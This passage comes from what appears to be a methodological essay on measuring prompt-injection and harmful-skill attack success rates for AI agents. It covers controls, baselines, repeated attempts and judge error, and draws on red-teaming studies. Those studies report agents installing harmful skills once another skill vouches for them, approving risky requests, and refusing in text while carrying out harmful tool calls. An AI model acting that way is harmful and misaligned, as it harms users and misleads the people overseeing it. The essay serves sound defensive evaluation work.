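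More recently, *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) found a similar pattern within one model. It tested agents that write code to control physical devices, and none of them refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded episode. GPT-6 Astra's ASR was 72% at low reasoning effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. Since the model never refused, refusal cannot explain the attacks that failed at low effort. The percentages are consistent with only about 35 episodes per setting, so the difference between low and medium could be a single episode, but the increase at high effort is less likely to be noise. If a baseline is low because the model is weak, it should be measured again whenever the model changes.

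Agents can also stop because they lack information, rather than because they are unable or refuse to act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under the default prompt on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. In the transcripts, the agent often put off financial actions because it lacked some of the details. To reduce this inaction, the researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A real user might well have supplied the missing details, and the agent would then have continued.

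The obvious way to tell these situations apart is to log each stage. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practitioner's guide, points out that two models can both score zero on an attack when one of them found and reproduced the vulnerability and the other never noticed it. The guide recommends partial credit for subtasks along the way. In the file example, the log for an agent with only skill B could record whether it:

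- loaded skill B
- opened the folder that contains the private file
- read that the file was private
- tried to change the permissions
- succeeded in changing them

An agent that stops before opening the folder gives no evidence of whether it is cautious, but one that tries to change the permissions and gets the file name wrong has shown a lack of caution, even though the harm did not occur. *Render Before Reading* captures such near misses with a relaxed score that also counts attempts with incorrect or incomplete details. AgentDojo's strict score counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack.

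A log is hard to interpret when the agent reads that the file is private and then does nothing. The agent may have declined silently, or it may not have known how to proceed. As with the full chain, a harmless version of the task can show whether the agent knows how to use the skill.

A positive control for the isolated condition would also help. The testers keep skill B as the only installed skill, but the request names the private file and asks the agent to give everyone access to it. This supplies the one thing that skill A would have contributed. If the agent complies in most trials, the low B-only rate came mostly from not finding the file rather than from caution. If the agent explains that the file is private and declines, while still completing the harmless version, that is direct evidence of refusal. SCR-CapFlow includes an explicit request only for agents with both skills.

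Without such checks, researchers have to guess why an attack failed. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes 20 attack scenarios, five of which never succeeded under any wording. It attributes this to the model's safety training, because all five involve destructive or highly privileged actions, and cautions that the protection may not generalise. That explanation is plausible for deleting database records, but less convincing for the two scenarios that the paper itself describes as having a benign outcome or intent: a standard provisioning operation and a search for a chief executive's contact details. Those two attacks may have failed for a more ordinary reason.

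### How much zero successes can rule out

Even if the outcome was possible and the agent reached the decisive step in every trial, an attack that never succeeded could still have a true success rate above zero. A simple calculation shows how far above zero it could be.

If each trial independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ trials in a row all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

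$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If there are no successes in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" in 1983. The true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 trials without a success, or 0.4% after 750.

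However, the 750 trials per condition in SCR-CapFlow are five runs of each of 150 cases, and runs of the same case may not be independent. If all five runs of a case always agreed, the last four would add no information, so the effective sample size would be 150 and the limit would rise to 2%. The effective sample size is probably between 150 and 750, and standard errors clustered by case can be used to estimate it.

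Opus 4.5 had no successes in 750 trials with both skills and a neutral request. Its true rate could be as high as 0.4% or 2%, depending on how closely the runs of each case agree. Since 2% is above the 1.2% it scored with skill B alone, the zero may not be a decrease. For DeepSeek-V4, the same uncertainty makes no practical difference, because an A-only rate of either 0% or 2% is far below 91.5%.

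The rule does not apply to a structural zero. The A-only condition also had no successes in 750 trials, but a limit of 0.4% is meaningless there because the scorer could not record a success. A milder version of this problem occurs when the agent never reaches the decisive step in some trials. Suppose an agent with skill B exposed no private files but opened the relevant folder in only 30 of 100 trials. Only those 30 count towards how often it exposes a private file it has come across, so the limit on that rate is about 10%.

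### Rare failures over many runs

A rate of 0.4% may sound negligible, but people use agents over and over again. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 0.4% and $N$ at 1,000, this comes to about 98%. An agent could therefore pass 750 trials without a failure and still be almost certain to expose a private file in the next 1,000 runs. To keep the chance of any failure in those 1,000 runs below 5%, the failure rate would have to be about 0.005%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 58,000 consecutive trials without a failure to support that figure, almost 80 times as many as SCR-CapFlow ran for each backend in each condition.

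The calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk. Suppose instead that the agent always exposes the file in 0.4% of folder layouts and never in the rest. A company with 1,000 employees, each with a different layout, would still have a 98% chance of at least one exposure. A single user who ran the agent 1,000 times on the same folder would have only a 0.4% chance of any exposure, but if their layout were one that triggers the failure, every run would expose the file.

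*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed attack for each task and then with up to 64 attempts, letting the attacker revise the attack after each failure. The fixed attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. With the revised attempts, the success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five agents.

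Neither of the first two figures matches the formula. GPT-5.5 started at 0.49%, and 64 independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks. The actual figure was more than twice as high, presumably because the revised attacks were better than the originals. Sonnet 5 started at 2.05%, and the same number of independent attempts would have succeeded on about 73% of tasks, but the actual figure was 31% even though the attacker could adapt. Its weaknesses were probably concentrated in a minority of tasks, with further attempts on the others achieving little.

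The rule of three would not have helped predict the result for GPT-5.5, because it bounds the rate only for more trials of the same kind. In the file example, if skill B alone never exposes the private file in 750 trials with the testers' original requests, they have learned little about what would happen if someone kept revising the requests until one worked.

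## Separating the skills from the request and the surrounding text

A high ASR with two skills may come from the request alone. Wang and colleagues tested this in their own work, and the result changed the interpretation of their most striking figure.

### One request, five sets of skills

The figure comes from SkillReact, the framework the researchers built to measure dangerous combinations of skills. They chose 13 pairs of skills that had each passed their scanner but together would let an agent download a program, save it and run it. Every pair included the same popular note-taking skill. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the text of both skills and asked it directly to download a script and run it. Haiku issued commands towards that goal in all 39 trials. It tried to download and run the script in 36 trials, and only to download it in the other three.

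All 39 trials in the 39 out of 39 result included both skills, so the result alone can't establish a composition effect. Other backends behaved differently with the same kind of request. In a smaller rerun with three of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all nine times, while Claude Opus 4.7 issued the download command eight times and never tried to run the script. These differences don't settle whether there is a composition effect either, because a real one could also vary between backends, as the one in SCR-CapFlow appears to do.

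Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the harmful request fixed and changed only the skills. They ran each of six other models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, three Qwen models and GLM-5.1) three times in each condition.

| Skills provided | Trials in which the model complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| The note-taking skill alone | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Its partner alone | 11 of 18 | 61% |
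| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| The suspect pair | 11 of 18 | 61% |

The models complied most often with no skills, and the suspect pair tied for the lowest rate. If the combination had caused the compliance, that pair should have had the highest rate. Wang and colleagues concluded that their trials measure how willing a model is to follow an explicit harmful request, and they no longer attribute the 39 out of 39 result to a particular pair.

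That conclusion is reasonable, but the control only removes the support for a composition effect in Haiku; it doesn't show that there is no effect. Haiku was not among the six models, and Wang and colleagues warn that the finding may not carry over to it, since models differ so much in how they respond to this request. Haiku might refuse without skills and comply only with the pair. Running the same 39 trials on Haiku with no skills would take little effort and would answer the question.

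### What the control could have detected

With no skills, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials, so the suspect pair could have raised the count by one at most. Because of this ceiling effect, the comparison with no skills could hardly show that the pair made models less cautious, though it could show the opposite.

Suppose that adding skills turns a fraction $h$ of refusals into compliance. If the rate without skills is $b$, the rate with them is

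$$b' = b + h(1-b)$$

With $h$ at one half, a baseline of 10% rises to 55%, while a baseline of 94% rises only to 97%. The skills have the same effect on refusals in both cases. Testers would need about 20 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, and about 750 for the second.

The unrelated pair is a better comparison because its rate of 67% leaves room for an increase of 33 points. The agent complied in one fewer trial with the suspect pair. But each condition had only 18 trials, so even if all the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 34 points lower to 24 points higher. The control makes a very large composition effect unlikely, but the suspect pair could still raise compliance by 20 points over any other two skills.

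The 18 trials also provide less information than their number suggests. When Wang and colleagues gave the same six models three of the suspect pairs, with nine trials per model, both DeepSeek models and Qwen3.6-plus complied every time, Qwen3.6-flash eight times, GLM-5.1 three times, and Qwen3.7-max once. If the models behaved similarly in the control, the first four were already at or near the ceiling with the suspect pair, so most of the information about a possible increase would come from GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-max, which together supplied only six trials per condition.

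The results for those two models also suggest that the skills may have made some backends more cautious. Models complied in 17 of the 18 trials without skills, so each model complied in at least two of its three. GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.7-max therefore mostly complied with no skills and mostly refused with a suspect pair. A request to run an unknown script may look out of place to a model that has just read instructions for managing notes and calendars. The evidence that the skills increased caution is thin, though, because a gap as large as 17 against 11 would appear in about 4% of experiments of this size even if the skills made no difference.

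A more basic limitation is that no skill ran. The six models had no working tools, so Wang and colleagues scored whether each reply went along with the request, whereas they had scored Haiku on the commands it issued. The control therefore measured how the text of the skills changed the models' replies. It could not have detected an effect like the one in the file example, because the first skill never produced output for the second to use.

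A model's replies are also an imperfect guide to its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests in an ordinary chat and again with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the second version. The wording also changed to mention particular tools, so access to tools may not account for the whole gap. But *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports the same mismatch within single trials, in which a model refused the request in text while carrying it out through tool calls.

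A score based on replies could therefore miss harmful actions in any of the five conditions. The 94% rate for the trials without skills can be at most 6 points too low, but the 61% rate for the suspect pair could be up to 39 points too low. Repeating the control with working tools might show a smaller drop, or even an increase.

### Neutral and explicit requests

SkillReact's control used an explicit request, which tests whether an agent will refuse to do something harmful when a user asks for it. A neutral request tests whether the agent will cause harm that nobody asked for. The same agent can give very different answers to these questions, as in this invented example:

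| Request in the file example | No skills | Skills A and B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the folder ready for a colleague | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| Find the private file and give everyone access | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

The skills account for nearly all of the risk in the first row, which is the relevant one for a company worried about accidents among its own staff. For a company worried about a malicious user, the second row is relevant, and removing the skills there would reduce the risk very little.

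Each kind of request therefore needs its own baseline. Subtracting the 1% in the first row from the 92% in the second would attribute 91 points to the skills, when almost all of them came from the request. For the same reason, the control in SkillReact doesn't refute the composition effect in SCR-CapFlow, where the main comparison uses a neutral request, and SCR-CapFlow's low baselines aren't evidence that composition caused Haiku's 39 out of 39.

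A baseline for an explicit request can be hard to construct. SCR-CapFlow's explicit request includes an instruction to use both skills, which an agent without them cannot follow. Testers can avoid this problem by describing the outcome instead. A request such as "Find the private file and give everyone access" makes sense with any set of skills if the agent has general tools for working with files.

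Other trials by Wang and colleagues show that comparing rates across requests can be misleading. An earlier set used short descriptions of capabilities in place of real skills and varied the type of attack and the form of the request. Sonnet 4.6 issued forbidden commands in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 27. With real skills and a direct request to run a script, the order reversed, with Haiku complying every time and Sonnet never. The form of the request also mattered within the earlier set. The three models tested issued forbidden commands in 17 of 81 trials, but in none of the 27 with the instruction hidden in other material.

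### Related text with no upstream skill

The request is only part of what an agent reads. In SCR-AuthBlur, Xie and colleagues varied the surrounding text to see whether advice from one skill (the upstream skill) would lead an agent to approve something risky at a later step. The cases cover decisions in areas such as security, finance and human resources, and the measured outcome is the share of trials in which the agent approves the risky request. They tested ten backends, with five trials per case at each of four levels of context:

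| Level | What the agent receives | Risky approvals, 52 audited cases | Risky approvals, all 118 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Unrelated text and no upstream skill | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| L1 | An ordinary description of the task and no upstream skill | 35.1% | 27.0% |
| L2 | Plain findings or a mild risk assessment from an upstream skill | 18.4% | Not reported |
| L3 | Stronger advice from an upstream skill, still without formal authorisation | 39.6% | 34.0% |

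Only 52 cases met the stricter audit criterion for L2, so Xie and colleagues left that level out of their main results.

The paper's headline figure for SCR-AuthBlur is a 71.8% increase in risky approvals over what it calls the isolated baseline. This figure compares L1 with L0 on all 118 cases, where the average rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, or by 11.3 percentage points. Neither level includes an upstream skill, so the increase measures the effect of replacing unrelated text with related text. Xie and colleagues accurately describe L1 in their appendix as a test of ordinary context, but in the abstract they list the increase among the risks of composed skill paths.

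L1 is a better baseline than L0 for measuring the effect of an upstream skill, because at L1 the agent already has text about the decision. Compared with L1, the stronger advice at L3 added 4.5 points on the audited cases and about 7 points on all 118, much less than the 25 and 18 points measured against L0.

Agents gave fewer risky approvals with the upstream skill at L2 than at L1 on all ten backends, by an average of 16.7 points. Plain findings may have reminded the agents of the risks, as a good advisory skill should. Alternatively, the L1 description may have contained details that made the request look legitimate and that L2 left out. The published descriptions of the levels don't include enough detail about the texts to decide between these explanations. The average rate at L2 was 3.8 points higher than at L0, but more than half of that difference came from one backend, Kimi K2, whose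 rate rose from 37.8% to 60.6%.

The balance between context and skill in SCR-AuthBlur seems to depend heavily on the cases, and an average over all 118 hides this. If the 52 audited cases are a subset of the 118, as the paper implies, subtraction gives averages for the other 66 of about 17% at L0, 21% at L1 and 30% at L3. In those 66 cases, related text added only about 4 points and the upstream skill's advice added another 9, so context does not explain everything.

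The effect of related text differs between backends. Across the 118 cases, related text alone raised Kimi K2's attack success rate from 47.3% to 81.9% but slightly lowered the rates of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1.

The increase from L0 to L1 might reflect the agent having more information rather than poor judgement. An agent deciding on a payment with only unrelated text to go on may decline because it knows too little. Once it has a description of the task, it may approve more requests of every kind, including risky ones. Testers could check this by adding legitimate requests to each level. If approvals of legitimate requests rose just as much, the added information would explain the increase. If only risky approvals rose, the related text would be making the agent less cautious.

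Comparing L3 with L1 also doesn't show whether the skill itself matters, because L3 adds both an upstream skill and that skill's advice. A matched-text condition would put the same advice into the context as an ordinary document, without the skill. If the rate of risky approvals still reached the L3 rate, the text alone would be enough to produce it, and a warning about skill combinations would address the wrong cause.

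### An endorsement and the skill that gives it

The effect was far larger in SCR-TrustLift, where the agent decides whether to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace, either with no endorsement or after an upstream skill has reviewed it and vouched for it. With 401 trials per backend in each condition, the average installation rate across five backends rose from 1.10% without an endorsement to 83.89% with one. Four of the backends installed the skill in more than 96% of endorsed trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%.

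The installation request alone cannot explain that increase, but the endorsed condition adds both an upstream skill that has run and a favourable verdict. Separating their effects requires four conditions, and SCR-TrustLift has two.

| | No endorsement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| No upstream skill | 1.10% | Not tested |
| Upstream skill runs | Not tested | 83.89% |

The more important missing condition is one in which the upstream skill runs but doesn't endorse the harmful skill. It could return a report of similar length that lists the harmful skill's files and offers no opinion. If agents then installed the skill in about 80% of trials, the presence of a security step would be enough to produce the effect, whereas a rate of about 1% would mean the endorsement was responsible. The low L2 rate in SCR-AuthBlur makes the second outcome more likely, since plain findings had little effect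 there, but that test measured approval decisions rather than installations.

The other untested case is an endorsement from outside any skill, such as a sentence in the user's request saying that the marketplace has checked the product. If agents trusted this sentence as readily as they trust a review skill, they would be vulnerable to reassurance in general, and the fix would have to cover documents, web pages and messages as well as skills.

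A third version of the report could warn agents about the skill. The warning should make them install it less often, but the control rate is already so low on most backends that a decrease would be hard to see. This floor effect is the counterpart of the ceiling in SkillReact. To avoid it, testers could check whether a warning stops agents from installing a harmless skill that they normally install. The endorsed condition also has a ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed the harmful skill every time, so a stronger endorsement could not have raised their rates. Testing weaker endorsements would show how little endorsement is enough to get agents to install the skill.

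These gaps affect what a developer should do about the result, though it is no less worrying for someone whose agent installs a harmful skill. If the verdict is the cause, developers could stop agents from treating another skill's verdict as permission, but that change would not be enough if any security step has the same effect.

### Unrelated skills and text of the same length

SCR-CapFlow cannot show whether the text of any two skills would have had the same effect. An unrelated-pair condition tests this by replacing the suspect pair with two skills that should not be able to produce the harm together. A matched-text condition replaces the skills with ordinary prose of the same length.

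Zhang, Shen and colleagues used both kinds of control in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026). They gave agents harmful requests together with harmless skills that explain how to carry out tasks, and counted the trials in which the agent took at least one unsafe action. By default, the agent received the three skills most relevant to its request. In one control it received skills drawn at random from the same collection, and in the other, unrelated descriptive text of equal length.

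Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of trials with the relevant skills, 43.4% with the random skills and 39.1% with the neutral text. The request, model and tools were the same throughout, so neither length alone nor the presence of skills in general can explain the rate with relevant skills.

The study's main experiment measured the attack success rate without skills. It tested five fairly small models on three benchmarks, one with household tasks in a simulated environment and two in which agents use software tools. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the published rates average 43.1% without skills and 53.4% with relevant ones. The rate with relevant skills was also 53.4% in the controlled comparison, so the two experiments probably cover the same combinations. If so, random skills made no difference compared with having none, and neutral text made agents slightly safer.

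These results are the opposite of those from SkillReact's control, in which compliance was lower with the suspect pair than with no skills. Several differences could explain this. Zhang and colleagues used many different harmful requests, let the agents use tools, and scored the actions they took. Their baseline near 43% left plenty of room for the rate to rise or fall. SkillReact's control scored replies to a single request that models nearly always accepted.

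Even so, relevant skills may have made the agents more able rather than less cautious. The same skills improved accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 points, the same as the average increase in unsafe actions. An agent that already tried to follow harmful requests but failed at the first step will take more unsafe actions once it has good instructions. In a comparison of 316 harmful requests with and without skills, 50 trials changed from safe to unsafe, but 11 changed from unsafe to safe.

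The study doesn't test for a composition effect, because it never ran the relevant skills one at a time. Its controls would fit easily into a two-skill experiment, however. In the file example, the testers could send the same request to agents with:

- skills A and B
- skill B and an unrelated skill
- skill A and an unrelated skill
- two unrelated skills
- neutral text as long as the two manifests
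- no skills

If the private file became public in 30% of trials with A and B and in 2% or 3% of trials in every other condition, neither the added text nor the number of skills could explain the difference. If the file also became public in 30% of trials with two unrelated skills, the combination of A and B would not be the cause.

For the file example, a pair of unrelated skills for converting currencies and formatting recipes would work if their manifests were about as long as the originals and similar in tone, and if the skills had similar permissions. One pair could have quirks of its own, so using several is safer. Drawing pairs at random from a registry is quick, but some may be capable of the harm. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou and colleagues found an average ASR of 3.1% for random pairs of unmodified skills, against 17.0% for pairs they had selected.

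### Matching the number of skills

Pairing skill B with an unrelated skill also gives the agent the same number of skills to choose from in the isolated and composed conditions. Agents usually see only the name and a short description of each skill until they decide to load one. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) studied how this choice changes as the number of skills grows.

One experiment first gave the agent only skills known to help with its tasks, then added others until the library contained 52, 102 or 202 skills. The tasks were ordinary work in areas such as finance and document processing, and the models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The analysis covered 2,545 trials.

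| Skills in the library | Fall in pass rate (points) | Fall due to the choice of skill | Fall due to the longer context | Trials in which the agent used no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the helpful ones | – | – | – | 12.0% |
| 52 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 16.1% |
| 102 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 28.3% |
| 202 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 38.5% |

The third and fourth columns split the total fall, apart from rounding, into a part due to the choice of skill and a part due to the longer context. To estimate the first part, Song and Wei held fixed how often the agent succeeded after each kind of choice and changed only how often it made that choice. They did the reverse for the second. The estimates for context are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the fall in the larger libraries came mainly from agents choosing the wrong skill or none.

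The two models failed in different ways. With 202 skills, Haiku used no skill in 65.9% of trials, up from 19.1% when it had only the helpful ones. Sonnet rarely did this, but it loaded at least one unhelpful skill in 14% of trials. The evidence that choice matters more than context comes mostly from Haiku; for Sonnet alone, neither part of the fall was clearly different from zero.

An attack that depends on two skills can also fail because the agent doesn't chain them. An agent might chain skills A and B in 60% of trials, with an ASR of 30%, but chain them in only 30% of trials when its library has 200 skills. The ASR would then fall to 15%, even though the agent was no more careful with private files.

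The difference between one skill and two is probably too small to matter much, since even a library of 52 lowered success by only 8 points. The risk is greater when testers install the suspect pair among dozens of other skills for realism, then run the isolated condition with skill B alone. The agent will find skill B more easily when it is alone, which could raise the baseline and hide a real composition effect. A library of 50 other skills could also contain something that exposes the file without skill A or B, which would exaggerate the composition effect. Song and Wei measured success on useful tasks, so testers cannot use their figures to determine how much to correct an ASR. A fair comparison would give the agent 52 skills in both conditions and replace only skill A in the isolated one.

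The replacement for skill A should not resemble skill B. In one of Song and Wei's tasks, the agent had to count coins in a video game recording, and it kept choosing a skill for extracting video frames instead of the skills meant for the task. If skill B changes permissions and testers replace skill A with another skill that does the same, the agent might load the replacement instead of B. The isolated rate would then be too low, and the combination of A and B would look more dangerous than it is. Testers can catch this by recording which skills the agent loads in each trial.

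## Scoring both sides by the same rule and the same number of attempts

Testers can create a false difference between the two conditions by counting attempts or judging outcomes differently in each, even if the skills, request and surrounding text match. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two requirements that together are enough to make attack success rates comparable.

Conceptual coherence means that the probabilities behind the two rates (the estimands) are worth comparing. In the file example, the testers could estimate both the chance that an agent with skill B exposes the private file in one run and the chance that an agent with both skills exposes it at least once in 25 runs. Both probabilities are well-defined, but the difference between them isn't the effect of skill A.

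Measurement validity means that each rate measures the probability it is supposed to. If a language model scores the trials and raises more false alarms when two skills are installed, the rates will differ even if the agent is equally safe in both conditions.

Meeting one requirement doesn't make up for failing the other. Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers often cannot fix either problem afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail, which is a good reason to keep the result of every attempt.

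### One attempt against many

The formula for rare failures over many runs also applies to repeated attempts. If each of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, while 25 attempts produce at least one success 22% of the time. If the testers made one attempt per case with skill B alone and 25 with both skills, they would report success rates of 1% and 22% for two agents that behave identically.

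Published comparisons have given one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 study that reported success rates on Llama 2 of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a competitor. For each harmful prompt, the new method generated 392 responses (eight from each of 49 settings) and picked the most promising, while the competitor had only one response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

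They also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They asked a smaller Llama 2 model each of another study's 160 prompts 50 times, unmodified, at a setting that makes answers highly variable. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. In the study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model and most of the others were below 60%, although the two studies used different judges.

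Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same pattern at an ordinary setting. Llama 2 complied with none of 50 harmful requests when each was asked once, but with half of them when each was asked 100 times. They recommend giving the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack, alongside a single-attempt baseline. In a two-skill experiment, the isolated and no-skill conditions likewise need as many attempts as the composed condition, alongside single-attempt baselines.

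### What agent evaluations report

Some agent evaluations now publish attack success rates for both one attempt and many. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried each of five attack tasks 25 times in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Anthropic published similar figures in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column of the table applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

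| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five attack tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect prompt injection | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
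| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row, probably because the risk is concentrated in some cases, as in the folder layouts example. Testers therefore can't use the formula to convert a one-attempt baseline into a 25-attempt baseline and have to run the other 24 attempts.

Anthropic's results show why both figures are useful. Opus 5 failed at similar rates in the coding test (0.56% of attempts) and a test of graphical computer use (0.54%), but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The roughly 15 successful computer-use attempts all came from that one scenario, which a developer could investigate and perhaps fix.

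Few developers publish enough data to make this comparison. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, and only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts.

Xie and colleagues ran five trials per case in every condition of SCR-CapFlow and averaged the results. If they had instead counted a case as successful whenever any of its five trials succeeded, the 1.4% average with skill B alone would have become a figure between 1.4% and 7%, depending on how the successes were spread across cases.

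The number of attempts affects the gap between the two sides even when both get the same number. Suppose skill B alone exposes the file in 10% of runs and both skills together do so in 30%, and that these rates are the same for every case. The gap is 20 points for one attempt, 42 points for five (41% against 83%), and only 7 points for 25 (93% against almost 100%). A report that gives only the 25-attempt rates would make skill A look nearly irrelevant. One attempt is the natural choice for measuring accidents during ordinary use, and several attempts suit an attacker who can try again.

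Unequal numbers of attempts can be acceptable if they work against the conclusion. Anthropic points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). That is fair evidence that Opus 5 resisted these attacks better, because the extra attempts could only have raised its rate. Similarly, if an agent with both skills did more harm in one attempt than an agent with skill B did in 25, the testers could conclude that the combination was more dangerous, but not by how much.

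### Matching the search for an attack

Testers also make attempts before the final test begins. Suppose they revise their request 50 times against an agent with both skills, keep the version that works best, and run it 100 times in each condition. Both conditions get the same number of final trials, but the isolated rate may be low because nobody looked for a request that works well against skill B alone.

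Searching for new attacks can greatly raise the measured success rate. In CAISI's tests of an agent driven by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of trials. Red-teamers then developed attacks for that model on some of the user tasks and tested them on the remaining tasks, where the best one succeeded in 81% of trials. If the testers in the file example tuned their attack only on the composed condition, they could find a similarly large gap even if skill A contributed nothing.

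The solution is to repeat the whole search in each condition, with the same number of revisions and the same stopping rule. The final test should use fresh cases, as CAISI's did, because whichever of 50 versions scores best on the original cases will have done so partly by luck. Anthropic's coding test gave the attacker a large advantage by training and testing it on the same 40 scenarios, though the training was against earlier models. That is a reasonable way to test for worst-case risk, but in a two-skill experiment the attacker would need the same advantage in every condition.

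Separate searches will usually produce different requests, which conflicts with the rule that paired trials should share a request. The two designs answer different questions. With a shared request, the comparison measures what the skills add to that request. With separately tuned requests, it measures how much the combination helps an attacker who adapts to whatever is installed. Testers can answer both by running each tuned request in both conditions:

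| Request (invented rates) | Skill B alone | Skills A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on both skills | 5% | 60% |
| Tuned on skill B alone | 55% | 57% |

An attacker who adapts to each set-up could reach 55% without skill A and 60% with it. Removing the skill would therefore give the user little protection, even though the first row suggests that it adds 55 points.

Too few attempts can miss attacks that are possible but hard to find. In the prompt injection challenge described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier defence, and 506 against a defence that used a language model to detect attacks. A limit of 100 submissions per team would have turned some of those successes into failures. If attacks on skill B alone take longer to find than attacks on the pair, a short search will exaggerate the effect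 of combining the skills.

Testers should record how the search was organised as well as how many responses it used. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a fictional story. Rewriting led 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches and the story had one response. When they limited both methods to five responses and rewriting to a single search, the story led 66% to 16%. Both the number of searches and the number of responses changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to either alone.

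### When the judge makes mistakes

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful trials that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless trials that it flags by mistake. Harmful trials make up a fraction $a$ of the total and harmless trials make up the rest, so the expected measured rate is

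$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\times a + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

If the agent never does harm, $a$ is zero and the measured rate equals the FPR. A baseline of 1.4% could therefore come entirely from a judge wrongly flagging 1.4% of harmless trials. Even good judges can have a higher error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two peer reviews made the same criticism, and estimated that it wrongly reported a match 3.2% of the time. A security judge with that error rate would produce an ASR of 3.2% for an agent that never does harm.

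False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would report at least one success in 50 failed attempts about 39.5% of the time, assuming independent errors. Over 25 attempts the figure is 22%, which is also the chance of at least one real success when each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. A judge that seems accurate on single responses can therefore be unsuitable for scoring the best of many attempts.

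*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that the relative error from false positives grows as the true rate falls. A judge with a 1% false positive rate would inflate a true baseline of 0.5% to roughly 1.5% but barely change a composed rate of 30%. A claim that two skills are 60 times as dangerous as one is therefore much more sensitive to judge error than a claim that they add about 30 percentage points to the attack success rate.

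#### Errors that differ between conditions

If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

$$E(\mathrm{ASR}_{AB})-E(\mathrm{ASR}_{B}) = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(a_{AB}-a_{B})$$

Equal errors can't create a gap where none exists. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, a true gap of 30 points would appear as 22.5. The trouble starts when the errors differ, as in these invented examples:

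| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gap created by the judge** | | | | |
| Skill B alone | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Skills A and B | 5% | 90% | 10% | 14.0% |
| **A gap hidden by the judge** | | | | |
| Skill B alone | 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Skills A and B | 20% | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |

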